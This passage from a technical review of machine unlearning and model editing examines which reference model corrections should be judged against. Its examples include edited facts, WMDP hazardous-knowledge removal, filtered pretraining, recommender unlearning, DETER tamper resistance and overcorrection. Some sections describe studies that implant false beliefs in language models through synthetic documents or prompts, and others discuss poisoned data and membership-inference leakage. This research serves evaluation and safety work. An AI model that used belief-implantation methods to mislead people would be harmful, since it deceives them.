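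A human reviewer can handle each flagged comparison differently. Of the 100 comparisons that Min and colleagues flagged, a reviewer could flip the 47 wrong labels, keep the 38 right ones and remove the 15 ties. Automatic flipping cannot do this, so building a relabelled model good enough to serve as a standard will often require people to review the examples, despite the cost of annotation.

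## Corrections with no data set to remove

All the baselines so far start from a list of training examples, even if the list is incomplete, but many requests come without one. People ask a developer to change what a model says about some fact, remove an ability or stop a behaviour, and they neither know nor care which examples produced it. "Retrain without it" then has no definite meaning until someone decides which documents to leave out, because a developer can exclude documents from training but not facts or abilities.

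### Where to draw the line

Two examples from Yoon and colleagues show how wide the choice is. Suppose a developer has to remove "Paris is the capital of France". On the narrowest reading, the developer deletes every sentence that states this outright and retrains. The remaining data would still place the president and the ministries in Paris, so the retrained model could easily infer the capital. The data would also include the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France, which identifies the city, without naming it, to anyone who knows where the tower is. To block every such inference, the developer would have to delete so much that the retrained model would have little information about France.

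The other example is an ability: a developer wants a model that can't help anyone make a chemical weapon but can still teach chemistry. If only step-by-step instructions are removed from the training data, the model may piece together much of what is missing from textbooks, but removing the textbooks too would make it useless to students. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote questions to measure models' knowledge relevant to chemical weapons. They did not try to remove that knowledge because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

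### Three counterfactuals for an edited fact

Knowledge editing is a correction that replaces one fact in a model with another. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition of a good edit, which is that the model gives the new answer to the original question, answers rephrasings and logically dependent questions consistently with it, and answers unrelated questions as it did before. The baseline for unrelated questions is therefore the untouched model. The definition also requires answers to dependent questions to be consistent with the edit, but several different sets of answers can meet that requirement.

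If the developer edits the model to say that the capital of France is Lyon, the right answers to other questions depend on the imagined history.

| Question | Lyon was always the capital | The capital moved to Lyon last year | An ideal reasoner reads that Lyon is the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did parliament meet in 1950? | Lyon | Paris | Probably Paris, if a recent move is the likeliest explanation |
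| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Unclear, since it might have gone up in Lyon | Paris | Almost certainly Paris |
| Where does the president work? | Lyon | Lyon, or soon will | Probably Lyon, if the source is reliable |

Building a model for which Lyon was always the capital would require rewriting the whole training corpus and deciding how far the changes spread. If the original fact was an error in the data, this model is equivalent to the relabelled model, with corrected text instead of corrected labels. A model trained to reflect a change needs only the old corpus plus reports of the move, so it is the natural baseline when a fact has gone out of date. The ideal reasoner starts from the model's existing beliefs and revises related ones as far as the new evidence justifies.

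Even an ideal reasoner may have no unique way to revise its beliefs after a correction. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) describe twelve open problems, several of which concern what the edited model should believe rather than how to edit it. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and philosophers have no agreed way to rank these possibilities. Two reasoners with different background beliefs can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Edits usually consist of a prompt and a new completion, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source, so a reasoner can't tell how much to trust them.

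### A reference calculated from the training data

Hase and colleagues avoided some of these problems by generating a corpus from which they could calculate the ideal answer. It contained 204 million tokens and stated about 100,000 true facts about people, places and other subjects from the database Wikidata, in sentences of the form "subject, relation, object". Some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person was educated affected their probable occupation. They trained a language model with 83 million weights from scratch on this corpus, and it memorised over 90% of the facts.

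The reference is a Bayesian model, which calculates probabilities by counting. If the corpus contains N sentences about where someone studied, n of them name a particular school, and there are K possible schools, then

probability of that school = (n + 1) / (N + K)

For an occupation, the reference averages over the schools:

probability of an occupation = sum over schools of (probability of the school × share of that school's students with the occupation)

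The reference treats an edit as additional sentences, either 1,000 of them or just enough to make the new fact 95% probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the edit the reference assigns a 95% probability to a woman having attended university A and 5% to university B. If 40% of A's students and 10% of B's became politicians, the probability that she is a politician is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 38.5%. Before the edit, the two schools' probabilities were reversed, so it was 11.5%.

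Hase and colleagues ran 5,000 test edits with a small fine-tuning update that had been competitive with specialised editing methods in other work. The table shows how often the language model's answer agreed with the reference.

| Question | All edits, before → after | Edits that should change a dependent fact, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% → 100% | 90% → 100% |
| A dependent fact about the same subject | 93% → 76% | 97% → 1% |
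| The edited relation, for another subject | 92% → 91% | 91% → 90% |

The unedited model would also have scored about 1%, since it would have given the old answers. The edit changed one sentence but almost nothing that followed from it. On a benchmark that classed occupation as unrelated to education, the edit would have received an excellent score because the other answers hardly changed.

However, the result depends on the choice of reasoner. The corpus also states the woman's occupation directly, and the model had memorised it. As the formula stands, the reference reasoner infers her occupation from what her fellow students do and gives no special weight to the direct statements. Someone who had read many times that she was a film producer might reasonably still believe it after learning that she had studied elsewhere. A model retrained on the corpus with the new sentences added would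 probably do so too. The 1% therefore shows a large distance from this reasoner, but not necessarily from a retrained model.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge that many Bayesian models are possible and that a larger language model might do better. Their language model lacked basic logic even before the edits, and after learning a new fact it often did not accept the same sentence with "is true" added at the end.

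### Edits, fine-tuning and prompts

Editing can succeed on direct questions while also changing a model's answers about related subjects. AlphaEdit changes a model's weights in directions chosen to disturb its other knowledge as little as possible. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) used it to change 2,000 facts in GPT-J, an older language model. The edited model gave the new answer 99.75% of the time, and 96.4% when the question was reworded. But its score for leaving closely related subjects unchanged fell from 83.4% to 75.5%.

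Model edits score lower on more realistic tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual evaluation with one closer to real use. On a set of question-and-answer edits, the success rate of ROME, which overwrites the weights where a fact seems to be stored, fell from 96% to 59%, and the success rate of fine-tuning fell from 100% to 61%. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, found that text placed before the question often makes an edited model revert to the original fact.

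Fine-tuning long had a poor reputation as an editing method. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, attribute this mainly to earlier studies training on one fact until the model had learned it and then moving on to the next. Ordinary training, with several passes over all the facts in small batches, did much better and made fine-tuning one of the leading methods.

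Neither kind of weight change is clearly better than telling the model the new fact. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) used RippleEdits, which tests how an edit affects related facts. Looking up the new fact and adding it to the prompt scored 0.44 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.15 for ROME and 0.17 for AlphaEdit, though 0.44 is still far from full consistency. The unedited model with the fact in its prompt is therefore a baseline that an edit ought to beat, much as a guardrail is for unlearning.

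In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wanted a model not only to answer consistently but also to treat a new fact like knowledge from its ordinary training. This standard is close to the counterfactual in which the fact had always been different. They gave 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. The description stipulates which of the many possible worlds they meant. For instance, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, it can specify whether a year is still the same length.

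They compared three ways to implant a false fact: AlphaEdit, the most convincing of 20 prompts, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true. Prompting and fine-tuning both got the model to use the fact in practical tasks such as writing code for an oven, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. When a second model argued against the fact, the prompted model often gave it up, while the fine-tuned model usually defended it. Fine-tuning was less reliable for false facts that contradict basic science. In a stricter test on a smaller model, a classifier using the model's internal activations could still distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones.

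Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, combined the two approaches. They fine-tuned one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt, and then gave it new facts in the prompt. On simple questions, the share of responses that relied on a new fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When challenged, the model still held to the new fact less firmly than a model fine-tuned on that particular fact.

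The counterfactual determines what counts as success in these two studies. The original model scored so low partly because, when it went along with a new fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. Naming the source is a failure if the model should behave as though it had always known the fact, but appropriate if it has just learned of a change. Similarly, an ideal reasoner should give up a false belief when someone presents good arguments against it. Most editing tests replace truths with falsehoods, as Hase and colleagues point out, whereas a developer fixing an error usually does the reverse. Earlier work had found that errors are harder to correct than to introduce.

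Edits can also have side effects that tests of facts would miss. In *CRANE* (2026), an image-and-text model that reasons step by step gave no answers in the proper reasoning format after fine-tuning. Further training usually weakens an edit, according to *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025).

### What a low score on hazardous questions means

WMDP has about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A correction succeeds if accuracy on these questions falls while general ability stays the same. Li, Pan and colleagues had a sample of hazardous papers to use in the correction, but no list of everything the model had learned the subject from. A model retrained without the sample would still be trained on the same knowledge in other papers and web pages. The questions define what the corrected model should be unable to answer, but many different training sets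 could produce such a model.

Without a retrained model, the usual target is 25%, the score from guessing among four options. Li, Pan and colleagues came close with CUT, a fine-tuning method that pushes the model's internal representations of hazardous text in the direction that separates "You are a novice" from "You are an expert". It lowered one model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the model's score on a general exam fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Accuracy was similar on 122 biology questions too sensitive to publish, both before and after the correction, so the public score is a reasonable guide to more dangerous knowledge of the same kind.

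But a good test-taker who knows no biology would score above 25%. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. Three language models all answered 32% of the questions correctly when they saw only the answer options. A score near 25% may be fine for safety, but it is therefore poor evidence that the model resembles one that never learned the subject.

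### Models that never read the hazardous text

*Deep Ignorance* comes closest to providing the missing reference. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens per model. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which a filter had removed documents related to biological threats. The filter flagged every document containing at least two of 6,178 keywords, which a language model had extracted from the hazardous papers behind WMDP. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the text for a shorter final phase. Weaker versions passed flagged documents to a classifier, which kept some of them.

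The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same amount. They therefore represent a developer who replaced the hazardous documents rather than training on less text. The multiple-choice column excludes questions the three models could answer from the options alone. In the next column, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score about 25% on both.

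| Filter in main training | Filter in final phase | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average of general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

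All the filters greatly reduced hazardous knowledge with little or no loss of general capability. The differences between filters are too small to rank them, because the multiple-choice test has 868 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points.

On the full set of biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the strongly filtered one 39.9%. Suppose a correction lowered the unfiltered model's score to 30%. If the reference is guessing, the correction closed 82% of the gap, and a developer might try to push the score lower. If the reference is the strongly filtered model, it closed 177%. The figure rises to 196% with the model from the third row, which scored 41.2%.

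O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and report that the models were more than ten times as resistant as existing post-hoc safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The circuit-broken model scored slightly lower than the filtered one on multiple-choice questions, but it had kept more of the knowledge, since even training on harmless encyclopedia text soon undid the safeguard.

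O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, much as Slocum and colleagues had implanted single false facts. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone and often raised the hazardous-knowledge score, perhaps because the documents made the models better at spotting likely answers.

### The filter's boundary becomes part of the baseline

On labelled test documents, the keyword filter caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its keywords include "coronaviruses", "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". Strong filtering therefore also removes a good deal of ordinary medicine from the training text. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier with a much less cautious threshold, the filter removed only 0.94% of the main training text, about a ninth as much. Each version of the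 filter gives a different baseline for what the model would know if it had never read hazardous biology, because each treats different material as hazardous.

WMDP counts virology as knowledge to keep. Li, Pan and colleagues criticise their own method because it removes virology, whereas O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their test of harmless biology because it overlaps too much with the WMDP questions. Retraining can't settle where the boundary between knowledge to remove and knowledge to keep should be, because the developer has to choose one before training the reference model. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not try to solve this problem and used the existing WMDP questions as their target.

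The filtered models have other limits as a reference. They are small and not competitive with other open models of their size. They are also a direct reference only for the unfiltered model trained alongside them. Researchers could apply a correction to that model and compare the result with the filtered models, but developers of other models would have to extrapolate. The filtered models also answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a model can still use information it never learned in training.

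A model trained on filtered data may not be a suitable baseline for judging corrections to behaviour. In work that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge depends on precise facts from a small share of the documents, whereas toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests does not. If so, a model trained without examples of a behaviour may still show it, and a correction that matched this model perfectly would not satisfy the person who asked for the correction.

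### Is a stated policy enough?

Some of these requests may not need a counterfactual. A policy could list the questions a model must refuse and the related ones it must still answer, set a pass mark for each, and describe the attacks the model has to withstand. Someone worried about weapons wants the model to give no help in making them, regardless of what a differently trained model would have said. If a model trained on filtered data can still use a dangerous passage in its prompt, matching that model isn't enough to prevent such help.

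Yoon and colleagues take roughly this view of requests that name a subject or a behaviour, and reserve the word "unlearning" for data deletion. They add that even using a map of related facts to decide what else to remove requires choosing how far to follow the connections.

One argument for a counterfactual is that it covers cases the policy does not list. Nobody can write down every question whose answer should change when the capital of France does, but "answer as if the capital had moved last year" covers the ones nobody thought of. Hase and colleagues raise a possibility that favours the policy. If a language model is more like a database than a person with beliefs, its developers are responsible for keeping the entries consistent and can't expect one edit to revise the rest.

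Policies also tend to imply a counterfactual. "No loss of general ability" normally means no loss compared with the uncorrected model. Like relearning tests, a requirement to withstand further training also needs a reference, because a fixed limit on the score could fail a model that never had the knowledge. A developer could set the limit using the filtered models, which show roughly how fast a model without the knowledge learns it.

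The two sides disagree less about hazardous abilities than this suggests. Either way, someone has to choose which material counts as hazardous, and a model trained without that material can then help show whether a low score means the knowledge is missing or only hidden. That distinction matters most when developers publish the weights. If users can only send questions to a monitored service, a clear policy and a demanding test of compliance may be all the developer needs. For an edited fact, the developer has to at least say whether the model should behave as if the fact had always been different or had recently changed, because the same answer can be right in one case and wrong in the other.

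## What it means to beat a retrained model

Papers on machine unlearning sometimes report that a correction beat retraining, which sounds impossible if the retrained model defines success. In one example from *CoUn* (2025), classifiers had to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the original model on the rest gave 94.70% accuracy on new images, and retraining gave 94.67%. *CoUn* counts the extra 0.03 points against fine-tuning because they are a gap from the retrained model, though someone who only wanted an accurate classifier would count them in its favour.

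### Fidelity and performance

The two readings answer different questions. A fidelity claim is about how close the corrected model is to the reference, while a performance claim is about how well it does a task. On a single test,

fidelity gap = |corrected − retrained|

performance gain = corrected − retrained

The fidelity gap can't be less than zero, so no correction can beat the retrained model on fidelity. Scoring two points above the retrained model is as much a mismatch as scoring two points below it. The performance gain can be positive, because the retrained model's score on a task is not an upper limit.

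A model can match the retrained model's test accuracy and still differ widely from it on other measures. In an experiment in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026), a classifier had to forget 1% of its training data. The untouched model was right on 75.5% of test examples and the retrained model on 75.3%, so doing nothing was at least as good as retraining on test accuracy. But the untouched model was also right on 100% of the forget set, compared with 75.2% for the retrained model, and a membership inference attack scored 76.1% against the untouched model and 49.9% against the retrained one. The untouched model's average gap from the retrained model was 12.8 points.

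Fidelity is usually what matters for private data, while performance is usually what matters for wrong labels. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) accordingly evaluated the correction of poisoned labels by accuracy on held-out data alone. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to undo damage. But it is a mistake to offer a performance gain as evidence of fidelity, for example by saying that a method "outperforms the gold standard" of unlearning.

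### Where the extra points can come from

A performance gain over retraining may be real but have little to do with removing the data well. An experimenter can check for each of six common explanations.

The lead in *CoUn* is almost certainly chance, since the scores varied by 0.14 points for fine-tuning and 0.24 for retraining. Chance becomes a bigger problem when a paper compares many corrections with one reference and highlights the best. If seven corrections are no better than retraining, and each has an independent 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975⁷, or 16%. Repeating both the correction and the retraining with several seeds, and picking the best method on data not used in the final comparison, helps guard against this.

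The reference may also be worse than it should be because its training stopped too early or used unsuitable settings. To check, the experimenter can train it until its score stops improving and tune it as carefully as the correction. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) reports that networks trained to convergence on half of a data set, and then on all of it, did consistently worse on new examples than networks trained on all the data from random weights. Logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, did not show this handicap. Corrections also start from old weights, so a large lead over a reference retrained on the same data is reason to suspect that the reference was poorly trained.

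A feasible retrained model still learns from any bad data that hasn't been discovered, and longer training doesn't fix this. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) reports healing 93.7% of the poison in one set of experiments, while retraining without the discovered poison healed 40.7%. An evaluation should therefore also compare the correction with the oracle, a model retrained without any of the bad data.

A corrected model can also score higher than the retrained model because it still benefits from the forget set. If the untouched model beats the retrained model too, the correction may simply have preserved that lead. A linear probe of the corrected model's internal features can then show how much it has kept. Gao and colleagues removed three of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and tested how well a probe recognised the removed images. It recognised 67% with the retrained model's features and 90% with those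 of a model fine-tuned on the other seven classes, close to the untouched model's 94%. If that fine-tuned model beat the retrained model on a related task, the obvious explanation would be what it had learned from the removed classes.

Corrections often include a repair phase, meaning further training on the retain set. In *CoUn*, fine-tuning took 6.3 quadrillion arithmetic operations and retraining 27.4 quadrillion, but the fine-tuned model also benefited from all the computation that had trained the original. A fair check is to give the retrained model the same repair phase, much as Sekhari and colleagues put their reference through the correction with an empty request. The gain then splits into two parts:

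corrected − retrained = (corrected − repaired reference) + (repaired reference − retrained)

In the invented example with 5,000 wrong labels, the corrected model scored 88% and the feasible retrained model 86%. If the repair phase alone raised the retrained model to 87.5%, additional training would account for 1.5 points of the two-point gap, and anything else the correction did would account for only half a point.

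Additional data can have the same effect. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) took language models trained on one large text collection, the Pile, and continued their training on another, SlimPajama. With a suitable learning rate, these models did better on SlimPajama than a model trained on it from scratch. This is consistent with the earlier result on warm-starting, because the from-scratch model here had never seen the Pile, whereas the from-scratch networks in the warm-starting study had the full data set.

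Finally, a correction may be designed for a goal that retraining does not address. *UNO* (2025) tested how quickly image generators relearned a kind of picture they were supposed to have forgotten. After 50 updates, every corrected model produced less of the removed content than a retrained model did on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. Retraining does not slow relearning, so a correction can beat it on that measure. To test whether the correction method itself explains the advantage, an experimenter can add the same goal to the reference, for example by applying a standard safeguard to the retrained model.

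### ERASE

Many of these explanations come up in a large set of experiments on recommender systems, the models that suggest products, films or songs. Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (March 2026) tested seven corrections in *ERASE*, using nine models, nine public data sets and five seeds. The models performed three kinds of task. Collaborative filtering predicts what someone will like from the choices of people with similar tastes. Session-based recommendation predicts the next item in a visit to a shop or music service, and next-basket recommendation predicts what someone will buy on their next shopping trip.

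Four of the corrections (SCIF, GIF, CEU and IDEA) use influence functions to estimate how the removed data changed the weights, and then adjust the weights to compensate. The other three (Fanchuan, Kookmin and Seif), which had the highest scores in the 2023 NeurIPS competition, disrupt the model and then repair it on part of the retain set. To disrupt the model, Kookmin resets some of the weights and Seif adds random noise.

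In one scenario, people asked the system to forget sensitive purchases or ratings, such as alcohol for someone with an addiction. The corrections handled one person at a time, up to 0.01% of all interactions. In the other, spammers had added fake interactions equal to 1% of the training data, and the corrections removed them in batches of 256 fake users. Each scenario has its own score relative to retraining:

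relative exposure = share of users the retrained model exposes − share the corrected model exposes

relative quality = (corrected ranking quality / retrained ranking quality) − 1

A model exposes a user if any of its top 20 suggestions is a sensitive item. Ranking quality is higher when the items people chose appear near the top of the list. On both measures, a score above zero means the corrected model beat the retrained one. The table covers six of the ten combinations of scenario and data, each with the recommender that performed best on it. A dash means the method didn't apply or its calculation diverged.

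| Correction | Sensitive: Instacart groceries | Sensitive: Books | Sensitive: Food | Spam: Dunnhumby shopping | Spam: RSC15 online shop | Spam: NowP music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIF | −45.0 | −5.2 | +4.3 | +5.1% | 0.0% | −4.6% |
| GIF | – | – | +18.3 | – | – | – |
| CEU | −38.9 | −21.8 | +3.7 | – | −50.8% | – |
| IDEA | −52.1 | +14.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Fanchuan | −37.0 | −19.3 | +0.3 | +9.9% | −22.8% | −17.0% |
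| Kookmin | −37.4 | +5.2 | +2.1 | +4.9% | −20.5% | −34.7% |
| Seif | −22.7 | −2.3 | −2.6 | +2.7% | −99.9% | −23.3% |

When a corrected model does worse than a retrained one, the result is easy to interpret. On Instacart, the retrained model still showed sensitive items to 37% of the people who had asked it not to, and the model corrected with SCIF showed them to 82%. On RSC15, Seif almost completely destroyed the recommender, probably because it added noise again with every batch.

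The two largest leads are not successes either, because a recommender that no longer suggests anything useful will often suggest fewer sensitive items too. GIF led by 18.3 points on Food, but its ranking quality had fallen to 0.13%, compared with 1.08% for the retrained model. On Books, IDEA's ranking quality was 0.00%, compared with 4.12% for the retrained model.

On Dunnhumby, SCIF beat the retrained model by 5.1% but did no better than the untouched model, which still had all the spam in it. SCIF and the untouched model both had a ranking quality of 10.07%, compared with 9.58% for the retrained model. The spam apparently did this recommender no harm, and SCIF's lead over the retrained model could well be chance, since the standard deviations over the five seeds were 0.60 and 0.33 points. Fanchuan scored 10.53%, but its lead over the untouched model was also smaller than the variation between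 seeds.

SCIF's most convincing result is that it nearly matched retraining on RSC15. The spam had done damage there, since retraining without it improved the ranking quality of all four recommenders by 0.8 to 0.9 points. SCIF came within 0.04 points of retraining on each of them, and took one or two minutes per batch instead of 6 to 24 hours.

Lubitzsch and colleagues also found that some corrected models ranked items better than retrained models after forgetting sensitive items. They attribute this to the one-day time limit they set for training, retraining and correction alike. Retraining starts from random weights and may run out of time, while the repair phase continues from an already trained model. They expect the lead to shrink if retraining can run long enough. Their figures for collaborative filtering allow a rough test of this. The last three columns give ranking quality.

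| Data | Recommender | Retraining time | Retrained | SCIF | Kookmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | BPR | 1.8 hours | 9.54% | 8.66% | 8.85% |
| MovieLens | LightGCN | 22.4 hours | 9.15% | 10.58% | 10.47% |
| MovieLens | SGL | 22.8 hours | 8.31% | 9.56% | 10.73% |
| Food | BPR | 2.5 hours | 0.54% | 0.54% | 0.54% |
| Food | LightGCN | 5.8 hours | 0.89% | 1.46% | 1.46% |
| Food | SGL | 4.0 hours | 1.08% | 1.81% | 1.83% |

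The MovieLens results fit well with the explanation that the time limit cut retraining short. The corrected models beat the retrained ones only for the two recommenders whose retraining took almost the whole day, and did worse for the one that finished in under two hours. But the time limit can't explain the Food results for LightGCN and SGL, where retraining finished in four to six hours. The corrected models still scored 64–69% higher than the retrained ones.

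CEU also reached 1.46% with LightGCN on Food. Since three different corrections reached the same score, they probably all left the untouched model's score almost unchanged. If so, the untouched model was already far better than the retrained one. Removing 0.01% of the data can hardly explain such a large difference. Retraining may have stopped too early or used unsuitable settings. The published results for sensitive items omit the untouched model, so we can't tell from them whether the corrections improved anything.

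### Harder to teach than a model that was never taught

A much clearer example of beating the reference comes from language models, though the method was not a post-hoc correction. In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi set out to build models that are hard to teach a dangerous subject, even for someone who has the weights. They used medicine as a harmless substitute and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights from scratch.

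The baseline is a model trained on filtered text. A classifier ranked the training documents by medical content, and Glarou and Jaggi removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of the text. This removed about 99% of the medical documents and many non-medical ones, so the filtered model is close to one that was never trained on medical text. DETER trains on the same filtered text, but after every 50 ordinary steps it takes one step of gradient ascent on the removed documents that ranked as most medical, which adds about 2% to the computation.

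Glarou and Jaggi measured resistance by fine-tuning each model on medical papers from PubMed and counting the tokens it needed before it could predict such papers as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. The table gives results for the largest models, with losses in nats relative to the ordinary model. They applied the post-hoc correction, RMU, to the finished filtered model.

| Method | Loss on medical papers | Loss on general text | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
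|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | +0.21 | −0.02 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | +4.05 | +0.06 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +8.04 | +0.01 | 2.09 million |

DETER needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone, up from three times for the smallest models. It had little effect on general text but did somewhat worse than filtering on biology questions.

DETER is much worse than filtering at imitating a model that was never taught medicine. A person who has never studied medicine can still guess how many sentences in a medical paper will end, and so can the filtered model. Its loss of +0.21 means that it typically gives the right next token about 81% of the probability that the ordinary model does. The DETER model typically gives it about 1/3,100 of the ordinary model's probability, so anyone who showed both models a medical paper could tell them apart at once.

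Both results arise because DETER trains the model to predict medical text badly, while filtering only withholds that text. The filtered model has still learned English, biology and chemistry, which should make medicine easy to pick up, and nothing in its training opposes that. Fine-tuning a DETER model also has to undo the training against medical text. But that training uses documents that a never-taught model never sees. A hospital that had to delete patients' records could not meet the formal definition of unlearning by training against those records, because they would still shape the model.

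Starting with a higher loss may explain some of the resistance, but it can't explain all of it. RMU's initial loss was about halfway between those of filtering and DETER, yet RMU added only 0.05 million tokens of resistance. A separate test, on models with 224 million weights, compared two ways of keeping the running averages that guide training: separately for the two kinds of step, or shared between them. Sharing raised the initial medical loss from +8.1 to +25.2 but lowered the resistance from 3.4 to 2.5 times that of filtering.

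Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to a finished, filtered model with 521 million weights, using the same documents. This increased the fine-tuning needed by at most 6%, whereas suppression during training increased it more than thirteenfold. A developer with an existing model therefore can't expect the same benefit from a post-hoc correction.

The resistance is also modest in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are only 0.01% of the amount used to train the model, so someone trying to restore a dangerous ability could easily use that many. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model with only one seed, and they don't know whether the results carry over to larger models or to subjects that are actually hazardous.

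### What a paper has to report

A paper that claims to beat retraining should first say whether it is measuring fidelity or performance. For fidelity, it should give the corrected model's distance from the retrained model and, for scale, the distance between retrained models. For performance, it should give the scores of the untouched, corrected and retrained models on the same test, with the variation over several seeds. Vedernikov's comparison of these three models has a good layout to follow.

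Readers also need to know how long the reference model was trained, why training stopped and who tuned its settings. If the data being removed was bad, they need an estimate of how much bad data remains in the retain set. A comparison of resources should include all the data and computation used to produce each model, including the original training. If the correction includes a repair phase, the retrained model should go through the same phase.

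One number is rarely enough to compare a corrected model with a retrained one. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* recommends reporting the retrained model's predictions together with how far the removal shifts them and how well the model still does on the remaining data. *ERASE* shows why this helps, since GIF's 18-point lead is less impressive alongside the ranking quality. A developer who can't finish training the reference model can still make an accurate claim by stating the limit, as in "better than one day of retraining".

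## Overcorrection

A correction can go too far, usually by accident, though DETER did this on purpose with medical text. Overcorrection takes two forms. In overshoot, the corrected model does worse on the forgotten examples than a reference model that was never trained on them. In spillover, the corrected model loses something the reference model keeps.

overshoot = corrected model's loss on the forget set − reference's loss on the forget set

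spillover = reference's score on everything else − corrected model's score on everything else

A positive overshoot means the correction went too far by that measure, and a negative one means the forget set still has some influence. The value depends on the reference, so calling a model "overcorrected" means little without a named reference. In the invented example with 5,000 wrong labels, the corrected model's 88% accuracy overshoots the feasible retrained model's 86% but falls short of the oracle's 90%.

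*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) tests a correction called hiding, which deletes the part of the final layer that produces the score for one class, so the model can never give that label again. The paper uses hiding on CIFAR-10 both to forget 100 images of a class and to forget the whole class. Hiding changes the model in the same way in both cases, and the model then misclassifies all the forgotten images and 21.0% of the test images.

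A model retrained without the 100 images had a test error of 14.6% and got only 19.3% of those images wrong, because it had learned the class from the other examples. For a request to remove only those images, hiding therefore left the error on them about 81 points too high and the test error about six points too high. A model retrained without the whole class got 100% of the class wrong and had a test error of 21.1%, so for a request to remove the class, hiding matched the reference almost exactly. Only the error rates matched, however, since the model quickly relearned the removed images after hiding.

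### How overshoot gives the deleted data away

Suppose a retrained model has an average loss of 1.2 on both the deleted photographs and photographs never used for training. The corrected model also averages 1.2 on the never-used photographs, but 4.0 on the deleted ones. Anyone who can measure the corrected model's loss can find the deleted photographs by flagging those with a loss above 2.5.

The threshold's accuracy depends on how much individual losses vary. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold catches 99.9% of the deleted photographs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the unseen ones. With 100 deleted photographs among 10,000 unseen ones, it would flag about 150, two thirds of them deleted. A basic membership inference attack would miss the deleted photographs because it flags only unusually low losses.

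Before the correction, the same photographs had low losses like the rest of the training data. An attacker could have worked out that the developer had trained on them, but not that anybody wanted them removed. In an experiment by Golatkar and colleagues, random labelling left the model's predictions spread nearly evenly over the classes for every forgotten image. A retrained model makes confident predictions for some of those images and uncertain ones for others. They warn that such a correction may reveal more about the forgotten images than the original model did. They call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

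An evaluation rewards overcorrection if it treats lower accuracy on the forget set as better. It would rank hiding, with 0% accuracy on the 100 images, above retraining, with 80.7%. More elaborate scores can have the same flaw. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, examined a score for TOFU that combines how much a model has forgotten with how useful it remains. The retrained model scored 0.641, while a correction called WGA, a reweighted form of gradient ascent, scored 0.692. But WGA's privacy leakage was +54%, a sign that the forgotten answers were suspiciously unfamiliar to the model. A developer who tuned the correction for the highest score would have chosen that model.

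### Why gradient ascent does not stop in time

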